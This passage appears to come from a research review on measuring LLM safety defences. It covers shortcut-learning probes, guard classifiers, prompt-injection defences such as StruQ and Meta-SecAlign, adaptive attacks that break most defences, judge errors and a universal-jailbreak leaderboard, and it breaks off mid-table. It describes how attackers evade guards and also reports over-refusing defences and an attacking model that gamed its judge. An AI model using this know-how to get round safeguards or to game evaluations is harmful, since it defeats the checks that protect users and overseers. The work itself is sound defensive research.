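LODO testing shows that a probe does badly on a new dataset, but not which cue misled it. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) changed the prompts to identify the cue. They trained each probe on one malicious and one benign dataset, which makes shortcuts as easy as possible to learn. Accuracy on new prompts from the same two datasets was above 98%. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe with 99.5% accuracy on familiar data caught 29.0% of HarmBench prompts and 41.7% of AdvBench prompts. Probes on larger models did no better, and one on Llama-3.1-70B caught less than 1% of the prompts in either dataset.

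Fomin's probe on the same 8B model was trained on 16 datasets and caught 42.8% and 90.8%. The two studies differ in other ways, including the type of classifier, but the comparison suggests more varied training data helps a lot but doesn't solve the problem.

Wang and colleagues next trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that uses only how often short word sequences occur in each class. Its accuracy on familiar data was between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. A classifier can therefore reach high accuracy on these datasets without representing what the text means, although the probes may still have done so.

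A more direct experiment kept the phrasing of the malicious prompts but removed the harm. GPT-4o replaced the dangerous content with something innocent, so a question about making a weapon might become one about making bread. A probe trained on AdvBench with Llama-3.1-8B had classified 99.5% of the original prompts correctly, but it classified only 20.6% of the cleaned ones correctly, wrongly flagging the rest as malicious. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts to change their style, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The paraphrasing left the content unchanged, so the original phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms.

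Wang and colleagues did not paraphrase the original malicious prompts in the same way, so the experiment doesn't show whether the probes could detect harm without the usual phrasing. A probe that called every paraphrased prompt benign would have scored 100% on the last step. Wang and colleagues did show that vocabulary matters as well as phrasing, since the probes flagged between 40% and 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which use alarming words innocently.

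### Trigger words and position

Defences against prompt injection can learn equally shallow rules. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for these rules by testing defences only on harmless prompts, so any refusal was a mistake.

In training data for these defences, the injected instruction often comes last, after the user's real task, so a model can learn to ignore or refuse whatever comes last. Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and recorded how often the model refused each. They tested two methods of fine-tuning against injections, StruQ and SecAlign, on two LLMs. The table shows refusal rates for questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

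| Model | Defence | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The undefended models responded to both questions in almost the same way, so the difference came from the defence. The size of the effect depends on both the model and the defence, since SecAlign had the smaller effect of the two defences on Llama 3 but the larger one on Mistral.

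*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes the same shortcut in an agent. When the system prompt and the user's message both contained legitimate instructions, the defended model ignored the user's, which came last, and returned an empty answer. The remedy was to place about half of the simulated injections at the beginning of the untrusted data instead of the end, so that position no longer reliably identified an injection. In an example from AgentDojo, the retrained model called the right tool. One example doesn't establish how often the remedy works, but the remedy follows directly from the cause. It addresses only the position cue.

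The other rule concerns words common in attacks. Li and colleagues tested five guard classifiers on 113 harmless prompts, each containing three such words, and on the same prompts without them. They also measured how often the guards flagged prompts in a larger set of ordinary ones.

| Guard classifier | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
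| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues say that a single trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50%. That figure comes from comparing Lakera Guard's results in the first two columns, which cover different prompts. The last two columns are a fairer test because they compare the same prompts with and without the trigger words. Removing the words lowered Lakera Guard's false alarms by only about 11 points, so something else about the prompts in the first two columns must have caused most of the difference. The effect was strong for ProtectAI's detector, at 30 points, and large in relative terms for Prompt Guard 2, whose false alarms fell from about 13 prompts to two. Deepset's classifier flagged nearly everything with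 or without the words.

Li and colleagues also argue that defended models do worse on unfamiliar topics. When they added StruQ to Llama 3, its average accuracy on three sets of exam questions fell from 31.6% to 12.8%. They did not run the same comparison on topics covered in the defence's training, so the fall in accuracy may be unrelated to how familiar the topics were.

### Guard models on newly written prompts

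Companies that develop LLMs also release larger guard models, which are LLMs trained to judge prompts. Outsiders cannot easily check whether these models were trained on a public benchmark. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) therefore tested ten of them on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as academic research or ordinary business.

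Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The developers' *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives it an average F1 of 90.0 out of 100 for classifying English prompts. That average uses the better of the model's two settings on each of seven benchmarks, but a user would have to choose one setting without knowing which attacks to expect. The stricter setting alone averages about 86.

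The two sets of prompts differ in their mix of labels. Only 10 of the 145 new prompts were harmless, whereas the public set included hundreds of ordinary conversations, which a permissive guard gets right by doing nothing. This could create a gap in accuracy even if the guard detected the same share of attacks in both. It can't explain Qwen3Guard's result, though. An accuracy of 91.0% on 1,300 prompts means 117 mistakes. Even if all 117 were missed attacks, the model caught at least 683 of the 800 public attacks, or 85%. On the new prompts it was right about 49 times in total, so it caught at most 49 of 135 attacks, or 36%. (The rows of Young's dataset table add up to 100 more harmless prompts than the stated total, but this hardly affects the calculation.)

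Young suggests that the guard models may have trained on the public benchmarks. That would produce such a gap, but so would harder prompts. A request for sensitive information framed as research is more difficult to judge than an old, obvious jailbreak, even for a classifier that has seen neither. Testing the models on new prompts written in the style of the public ones would help to separate the two explanations. If accuracy on those stayed near 91%, the new framing would be the main problem, and if it fell sharply, memorisation would be more likely.

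IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points, so the new prompts were not equally difficult for every model. Young recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise, not by overall accuracy. But a small gap alone doesn't make a guard good, since one that was wrong half the time on both sets would have no gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was also one of two guards that sometimes responded to a jailbreak by writing the harmful content instead of a verdict.

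### An attacker who can choose the prompt

LODO and newly written prompts both measure how a guard handles text it hasn't trained on. But the text is fixed, and nobody wrote it in response to the guard under test. Fomin warns that a classifier with a small gap may still fail against attacks designed to evade it.

Attackers can switch to the kinds of requests a guard misses. When each of the six entirely malicious datasets was left out of training, Fomin's Llama probe missed 27% of attacks on average, but it missed 57% of those in HarmBench. An attacker who noticed this could write every request in HarmBench's style. Those requests would still have to get past the LLM's own refusals, so 57% is not the attack success rate for the whole system.

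A shortcut also lets an attacker evade the guard in a way that held-out datasets don't test. If the guard treats anything that looks like an Enron email as harmless, an attacker can make a harmful request look like one. LODO tests whether the guard recognises attacks in their own unfamiliar style, and a dataset of attacks contains disguises of this kind only if whoever built it thought of them. An attacker who can see the guard's verdicts doesn't need to know the shortcut. They can try variations until one passes, and an adaptive attack automates that search.

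## Fixed benchmarks against attackers who adapt

A defence can end up fitted to a benchmark even if its developers never tuned it on that benchmark. Teams mostly test their defences on the same few collections of attacks. Reviewers look for a low attack success rate (ASR), and later teams build on the ideas that scored well. The field therefore tries many defences and keeps the ones with the best scores, as the single developer did in the earlier example.

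Suppose 100 teams each build one defence and test it once on the same public attacks. Twenty of the defences are narrow, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% on the public attacks and 80% on attacks designed against them. Five are strong, with ASRs of 4% on the public attacks and 20% on the designed ones. The other 75 are middling, with ASRs of 15% and 40%. If journals publish only defences with an ASR below 5% on the public attacks, they will publish 25, of which 20 are narrow.

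| Average ASR | All 100 defences | The 25 in print |
|---|---:|---:|
| On the shared public attacks | 11.9% | 2.4% |
| On attacks designed against each defence | 47% | 68% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the published defences look about five times as good as the average, but they do worse against an attacker who adapts. No team cheated or even tried a second version. The example shows only that this can happen. Measuring how often it does would require data on the defences that teams abandoned, which rarely leave a record.

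*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes two habits that make the problem worse. Some teams reuse fixed lists of jailbreaks and injections that worked on older models. Others run a generic attack program such as GCG with little compute and without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than how researchers tested defences for image classifiers a decade earlier.

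### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In a 2026 USENIX Security paper, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, using the methods they thought most likely to work against each. One method used gradients, another trained an attacking LLM by reinforcement learning, and a third had an LLM revise its earlier attempts. The fourth was a public competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In all four, each new attempt depended on how the defended system had responded to earlier ones. The original papers reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the 12 defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

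Circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign all rely on training. Adaptive attacks succeeded 100% of the time against circuit breakers on HarmBench, and in every case tested against StruQ. Against Meta-SecAlign, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. RPO, a system prompt optimised against known attacks, failed 98% of the time. Data Sentinel, which rejects an input if it distracts a model from repeating a secret key, failed in every case.

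The other seven protect agents from prompt injection without retraining the underlying LLM. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text so the model can tell it apart from its instructions, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are guard classifiers. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if it makes the same tool calls. The table gives attack success rates on 80 AgentDojo cases for a standard injection template and for the automated search. The last column shows how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro still completed.

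| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, template | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
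| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence added. OpenAI may have trained against the template, which had been public since 2024, or the model may be better at ignoring crude injections. Either way, anyone who tested a new defence on that model with that template would have reported a perfect score, even if the defence did nothing.

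The results for Gemini show that adaptation explains only part of the gap between the old scores and the new ones. Only PIGuard and MELON stopped the template completely, and Spotlighting barely reduced its success. Some of the near-zero scores in the original papers probably depended on the models or attacks those papers used.

PIGuard held up best among the guard classifiers, letting 71% of the attacks through. With 80 cases the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so its lead over the others is probably real, but the difference between 90% and 94% means little. PIGuard also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed. Protect AI's detector did the same but let 90% of the attacks through, so PIGuard's resistance doesn't come only from blocking more.

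Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences are no more robust than having no defence. That fits three of the four models they tested, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. They believe a larger budget would produce a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible, but these results don't establish it.

### Training on simple injections

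StruQ trains a model to follow the developer's instruction and ignore a second instruction planted in the accompanying data. The planted instruction appears either on its own or after a fake answer to the first. Meta-SecAlign trains a model to prefer an answer to the real instruction over an answer to an unrelated one planted in the data. Both generate their injections by fixed rules, so the injections don't become harder to resist as the model improves. Nasr and colleagues compare this to training image classifiers on images with weak or precomputed alterations.

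*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) had already reported part of the weakness. Against its defence, handwritten injections had an attack success rate of at most 2%. The rate for TAP, in which an LLM writes the injection, was 9% on Llama and 36% on Mistral. For GCG, it was 58% on Llama and 56% on Mistral. These optimised attacks fit the injected text to each task, while the handwritten ones use the same text every time. The researchers thought StruQ had not fully generalised to injections tailored in this way.

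Chen and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for StruQ. StruQ filters out the exact markers that separate instructions from data, so they tried nearly identical markers, which worked at most 1% of the time. GCG, which wasn't designed for StruQ, did far better. An attacker who knows how a defence works but tries only one idea can still produce a weak attack, so a paper that reports an "adaptive" test may have run a weak one.

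The claims for the SecAlign family have become more modest. *SecAlign* (2024) listed "strong security to unseen attacks" among the method's main advantages. The current version of *Meta-SecAlign* acknowledges that its model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks, citing Nasr and colleagues. In the paper's tests on a 70-billion-parameter model, the GCG attack succeeded 98.1% of the time without a defence, 53.8% with SecAlign and 47.1% with Meta-SecAlign.

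Nasr and colleagues write that Meta-SecAlign provides "essentially no protection against adaptive adversaries". Their search broke it almost as often as it broke the undefended Llama model (96% against 100%). But the training did make the attacker work harder, since the median successful attack took 37 queries, compared with 14 for the undefended model.

### What the attackers had that others may not

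The search attack that Nasr and colleagues tested could use up to 800 queries per case but rarely needed that many. Against the defended versions of Gemini, the median successful attack took between 14 and 46 queries, depending on the defence, which one person could type in an afternoon. The objection that the attackers had more resources than most real ones applies more to the reinforcement-learning attack. It ran 32 sessions of five attempts on each case and updated the attacking model between sessions, which takes money and skill.

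The attackers also had unusual knowledge. The attacking model in the reinforcement-learning runs received the methods section of the paper behind each defence, and the search used the guard classifiers' confidence scores. An outsider who attacks a finished product may learn only that it blocked a message. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design, because designs leak and a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search broke MELON 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with full details, so most of these failures didn't require inside knowledge.

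The 12 results don't form a ranking. Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences, following the original papers where they could, and they caution that the numbers are not necessarily comparable. They also left out defences in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted data, such as AgentDojo's tool filter, because the attack would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen cases. The results are therefore strong evidence against defences that must recognise or resist malicious text, but they provide little evidence about defences that limit what an agent can do.

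Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install. A detector may be useful to a company that mostly faces copied jailbreaks and can tolerate the false alarms. But the company can't use the detector's score on copied jailbreaks to predict how well it will stop an attacker who keeps trying.

Their attacks may also have been too weak. On 29 AgentDojo scenarios that both the search and the competition covered, the search succeeded in 69% and the human participants together in 100%. The participants were credited with a scenario if any one of them broke it, and up to several hundred people tried, whereas the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, only about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The search's 69% therefore underestimates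 what a determined group can do, though these results don't show that a typical person is a better attacker than the search.

### Agents under repeated attack

An earlier test of agents reached a similar conclusion with smaller models. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences, including detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing untrusted text and adversarial fine-tuning. They used 100 InjecAgent test cases and two agents, one built on Vicuna-7B and the other on Llama3-8B. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence they tried on each agent.

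Before any optimisation, the injections had succeeded 56% of the time on the undefended Vicuna agent and 9% on the undefended Llama agent. The defended Llama agent therefore failed far more often under the new attacks than the undefended one had under the original attacks. The new attacks were much stronger, and an undefended agent would probably have failed against them too, so this comparison doesn't show that the defences made the agent worse. The effect on Protect AI's detector is easier to interpret. It flagged 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

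Zhan and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defence, which outsiders don't have with a commercial model. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) tested a more realistic attacker, who sees only the defender's replies and whether each attempt worked. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a model must, for example, keep a password secret or review a paper fairly, and had three LLMs attack and defend in every combination. The attacker had up to 15 rounds, and the defender had no memory of earlier rounds.

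| Defender | ASR after the first round | ASR within 15 rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues' 2026 ICML abstract gives a slightly higher range of attack success rates after 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%. In both versions, all three models would have looked almost perfect on a single-message test. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so more rounds would probably have produced more failures.

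An attacker with 15 attempts has more chances to succeed than an attacker with one, even if it learns nothing between attempts. To separate the effect of learning from that of extra chances, Jain and colleagues ran three of the scenarios with an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the replies, and again with one that could not, giving each 15 attempts. The attacker that could see its earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and the other succeeded in none. In these scenarios, at least, the extra attempts helped only an attacker that could learn from them.

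They also recorded the messages from 62 successful contests and replayed them against all three models, reusing saved attacks as a fixed benchmark does. The messages worked again on the original model in 67.2% of trials, but on the other two models in only 11.8%. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 broke Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks developed against Gemini broke GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. Attacks collected on one model can therefore make another model look safe when an attacker starting from scratch would find its weaknesses.

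Those weaknesses were quite specific. In a larger follow-up, Claude revealed the secret in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3. When the attacker forged a claim of authority, Gemini gave in in 26 of 60 contests and Claude in none. The follow-up tested scenarios that had already shown large differences, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

The test may overstate how vulnerable products are if they remember a conversation. In a separate comparison, giving the defender a memory of earlier rounds lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 57.4% to 31.5%. An attacker can often get around that memory by opening a new session, unless the provider tracks accounts.

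### When the judge is wrong

All these figures depend on someone or something deciding which attacks succeeded. If the true ASR is $p$, the judge recognises a share $s$ of real successes, and it wrongly counts a share $f$ of failed attacks as successes, then the reported ASR is

$$\hat p = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose $s$ is 90% and $f$ is 5%. A defence with a true ASR of 1% scores 5.9%, and one with a true ASR of 5% scores 9.3%. The second defence fails five times as often as the first, but its score is less than twice as high. At the low ASRs that papers report, much of the score can come from the judge's mistakes.

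*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that existing judging methods considerably overstated how well jailbreaks worked, compared with human judgement. This kind of error makes defences look worse than they are, though other errors make them look better. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which compared four automated judges with human labels, notes that a judge's reliability depends on the requests, how the model tends to answer and the kind of output an attack produces.

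A judge that works well on one attack family may therefore fail on another. Suppose an attack gets the model to answer in an unusual format, and the judge recognises only 30% of the harmful answers in that format. With $f$ still at 5%, a true ASR of 60% would appear as 20%. A developer who saw that score could wrongly conclude that the defence had generalised to a new family, when the judge had missed most of the harmful answers.

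An automated judge's errors are more likely to matter under optimisation, because optimisation finds and exploits them. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments on StruQ, the attacking model learned to raise its score through a known quirk of language models unrelated to the defence. They checked all their reported attacks by hand to exclude such cases. A model can also learn to exploit a judge's errors if its developer trains it until the judge stops finding harmful answers.

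Short programs that check what an agent did avoid some of these problems, but they make mistakes too. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can miss a secret a model reveals while refusing, or count a model's approval of code it has already repaired. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, AgentDojo's automatic check sometimes gave the wrong result, and human judges had to settle appeals.

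### Test data in the training set

A score is also misleading if the model has trained on the test, as circuit breakers had with XSTest in Hu and colleagues' comparison. XSTest measures over-refusal, so the contamination doesn't affect the ASR. But a good defence must also keep the model useful, and a contaminated over-refusal score can hide how much usefulness is lost.

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports that, when the circuit-breaker models were trained without XSTest, the Llama version answered slightly fewer of the safe prompts and the Mistral version answered far fewer. The Mistral version had learned to produce gibberish as a defence, so its original score was a poor guide to how it would treat other harmless requests that sound dangerous. For Llama, the model in Hu and colleagues' comparison, contamination seems to explain only a small part of the good result.

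This could be discovered only because the training data was public. For closed models, outsiders usually have to compare scores on old and new prompts, as Young did with guard models, but that can't prove contamination. Keeping test prompts out of training solves only part of the problem. StruQ's developers avoided this kind of leak by using different instructions and different injected instructions for training and testing, but the defence still failed against other kinds of attack.

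### What the 2026 reviews propose

The three large reviews from 2026 all recommend replacing the single pass rate with more informative measures. Xu and colleagues propose seven measures for attacks, three for defences and four for judges, including whether an attack works consistently and whether it transfers to other models. They applied these to 13 attacks, five defences and four judges, and found that the results often contradicted conclusions based on attack success rate alone. They also call for continuous testing by human and automated attackers.

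Yu and colleagues want benchmark designers to state which risks they leave out. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, only 72 specified their coverage. Only 33 searched for new examples of a known type of risk, for instance by automatically varying prompts, and two looked for risks that nobody had anticipated. They recommend more open-ended searches and a way for outsiders to submit new attacks, with credit for those who do. They also suggest weighting each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

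$$\text{calibrated frequency}=(1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{prevalence}.$$

In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of requests involving violence or extremism and 84.8% of sexual requests. Violence made up 0.79% of real conversations and sexual content 5.93%. The formula gives about 0.15% for violence and 0.90% for sexual content, so the category with the higher refusal rate produces six times as many failures. (Their published table gives 1.15% and 0.12%, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

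This is a sensible way to estimate how often ordinary users receive an unwanted answer, but a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose the requests and wording that work best, however rare they are in normal use. The formula also ignores the severity of each failure. Yu and colleagues recommend grading severity separately. Such grades are included in 36 of the benchmarks, but only 14 of those include a principled reason for them.

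Ulurmak and Kurban recommend tests that change over time, as well as repeated tests of fixed model versions. But new tests can quickly become less useful. In an analysis they cite of 60 widely used benchmarks, which weren't specifically about safety, 42.9% of those less than two years old could barely distinguish the leading models, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. Changing the test also makes it harder to tell whether a defence improved or the attacks got easier. A developer can keep an old set for comparisons over time and use new attacks to check whether any improvement extends beyond it. If the ASR falls on the old set but not on the new attacks, the defence has probably only adapted to the old set.

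## Tests that separate learned attacks from learned harm

To find out whether a defence detects harm or only recognises familiar attacks, a tester needs cases where the two would behave differently. Several tests provide such cases, but none rules out every other explanation for its results.

### Holding out whole families

A tester can start by holding out a whole attack family, such as role-play, instead of single prompts. Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out tests do the same with datasets.

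Holding out a family of attacks from training works as a test only if the families differ in how they alter a request. Holding out every attack that produces malware, for example, would remove that subject from training but leave in all the methods of disguise. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, criticises existing jailbreak tests for grouping attacks by outcome instead of mechanism and for covering some families much better than others.

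A good result on a held-out family rules out memorised prompts and cues found only in the training families as explanations, but the defence may still be relying on a cue that the old and new families share. If the role-play prompts and the training prompts all keep the same alarming words, a defence that responds to those words will pass. The result also becomes less reliable if the developer uses the held-out family to choose among versions of the defence, so it is safer to choose with one held-out family and save another for a single final test.

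### Adding training families one at a time

To measure whether broader training is helping, a developer can train the defence on one attack family, then two, then more, and test every version on the same held-out families. A single held-out result doesn't show this. The table shows invented attack success rates (ASRs) for two defences.

| Families in training | Defence C, trained families | Defence C, held-out families | Defence D, trained families | Defence D, held-out families |
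|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2% | 78% | 2% | 74% |
| 2 | 2% | 77% | 3% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 75% | 4% | 37% |
| 6 | 3% | 74% | 5% | 21% |

Defence C learns each family separately, so training on six of them gives almost no protection against a seventh. Defence D improves steadily on families it wasn't trained on but does slightly worse than C on the trained ones, so someone who looked only at the trained families would choose C.

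The total number of training examples should stay the same, or the improvement might come from more data instead of more variety. The order in which attack families are added also matters, because the curve will drop suddenly whenever a family that closely resembles a held-out one enters training. Repeating the experiment in several orders shows whether one family causes most of the gain. The curve can also fall because the model is refusing more of everything, so each version needs a test on harmless requests.

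### Counting every way in, and the effort it takes

The tester should report the best-of-all attack success rate (ASR) alongside the average ASR. Adding attacks can raise the best-of-all ASR but never lower it, so two defences can be compared fairly only on the same attacks with the same budget. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful (2026)*, for example, gives nearly every attack a budget of 512 answers from the target model per request.

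Best-of-all ASR also accumulates the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 2% of failed attacks as successes. If its mistakes are independent, a perfect defence tested with ten attacks will have a best-of-all ASR of $1-0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. A person or a second judge should therefore check the apparent successes.

Judges can also make a defence look more effective than it is. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the main judge, an LLM, refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers. A second judge from another developer graded all 240 and found 167 harmful. Counting all 240 as failed attacks would have lowered each defence's attack success rate by seven to nine percentage points.

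A single ASR also doesn't show how quickly the defence fails as an attacker keeps trying. Suppose defence E fails every time on one request in ten and never on the rest, while defence F has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt at any request.

| Independent attempts per request | ASR of defence E | ASR of defence F |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 20 | 10% | 88% |
| 100 | 10% | Over 99.9% |

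A tester doesn't need a new experiment for every row. If $k$ of $m$ recorded attempts on a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $n$ of them includes at least one success is

$$1-\binom{m-k}{n}\Big/\binom{m}{n}.$$

If two of ten attempts succeed, the formula gives a 20% chance of success with one attempt and a 78% chance of at least one success with five. Averaging these chances over all requests, for each number of attempts, gives the full curve of success rate against attempts. The formula treats the attempts as interchangeable, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who learns from each failure. For that attacker, the tester has to run the attack to the end and record when it first succeeds.

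Testers also have to run the attack against the complete product, including any filters, as Xu and colleagues did. Even then, a defence can stop every leak without recognising harm. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) reports that usage limits alone reduced leaks of sensitive information from nine to zero. The attacks needed several messages, and the limit on requests stopped them before they finished. An attacker who waited between messages might still have obtained the information.

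Human working time is another measure of effort. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse of the earlier system, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests. Finding one for the later system took over seven hours, about 40 times as long. The ten-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, whereas the seven-hour one required a new jailbreak.

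Both systems would have the same best-of-all ASR if the test ended only when the expert succeeded, so the time the expert took is the more useful result. It shows real progress, but it comes from only two systems, tested in the category of misuse that companies defend most heavily. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and often found them much more easily outside biology. It also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack ($R^2=0.097$), so a more capable model isn't necessarily harder to break.

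### Crossing intent with format

Unlike these tests, a two-by-two test that crosses harm with format can directly show what a defence is responding to. The earlier example of two refusal rules similarly crossed harm with alarming wording.

The attack-like harmless prompts are easy to make. The tester takes the wrapper from a known attack family, such as a role-play story, and replaces the harmful request inside it with a question about baking bread. The table shows how often three invented defences refuse each kind of prompt.

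| Prompt | Defence G | Defence H | Defence I |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful, attack-like | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmless, plain | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmless, attack-like | 4% | 60% | 97% |
| Harmful, plain | 97% | 85% | 4% |

A common safety evaluation uses only the prompts in the top two rows, where all three defences look the same. The other rows show that defence G responds mainly to harm, while defence I responds mainly to format.

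H responds to both the attack format and harm. It refuses 60% of harmless requests in the attack format but only 2% of harmless plain requests, so the format alone adds 58 percentage points. Within the attack format, harm adds another 38 points, bringing refusals to 98%. If H responded only to format, it would refuse harmless and harmful requests in that format equally often. With 100 prompts of each kind, the margin of error on the 60% is about ten points, so chance can't explain the difference from 2%.

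A developer might accept refusals of a bread recipe in the attack format if honest users rarely write that way. This is reasonable for strings of random characters, but much less so for stories, translations or long conversations. H also has a safety problem, because attackers succeed with 15% of plain harmful requests but only 2% of disguised ones.

Real models show a similar pattern. R2D2 refused plain harmful requests less often than requests with an optimised suffix. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* found that attacks asking the model to adopt a fixed persona succeeded less often than the plain harmful request on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and suggests that safety training against these personas is the likely reason. The models may have learned to refuse the persona format, but confirming this would require testing harmless requests with the same personas.

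The bottom row should also include harmful requests whose wording gives no hint of bad intent. In one test in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026), such requests succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 61% for the best older attack. One guard classifier caught a moderate share of one version of these requests but gave no protection against another.

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a benchmark that scores a system by the same criteria before and during an attack. The comparison shows how much the attack weakens the system's safety, but not whether the system has learned the attack's format. The test has to be repeated for each attack family, because a defence may respond to role-play prompts according to their content and still refuse any prompt that ends in gibberish.

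### The rule of three

When a test produces no successful attacks, the true success rate may still be above zero. If each attack succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent attacks all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, zero successes in 100 attacks gives an upper limit of about 3% on the true success rate, and zero in 1,000 gives about 0.3%.

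The trials must be independent for the upper limit on the attack success rate to hold. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports no successful attacks on its defences in 400 runs. If all 400 were independent, the limit would be 0.75%. But the runs used only 55 types of attack. If runs of the same type always succeed or fail together, there are effectively 55 trials and the limit is about 5%. The undefended systems had already resisted at least 70% of the attacks, so most of the runs could not show any benefit from the defence.

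The limit also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way from the same source. If a thousand role-play prompts fail, that limits how often similar role-play prompts are likely to work, but not how often attacks that use translation will. If an attacker adapts to the defence, the attacks come from a different source, so the rule doesn't apply.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, used this rule when it ranked four leading models in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. Twenty-three of them can carry a harmful request on their own. The rest add to the attack, disguise its text or follow up on the model's answer. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations.

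The team tested 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 that an experienced attacker had chosen. It first tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Combinations that succeeded at least half the time in an area went on to 24 other requests there, and those that again succeeded at least half the time went on to the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one area.

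| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
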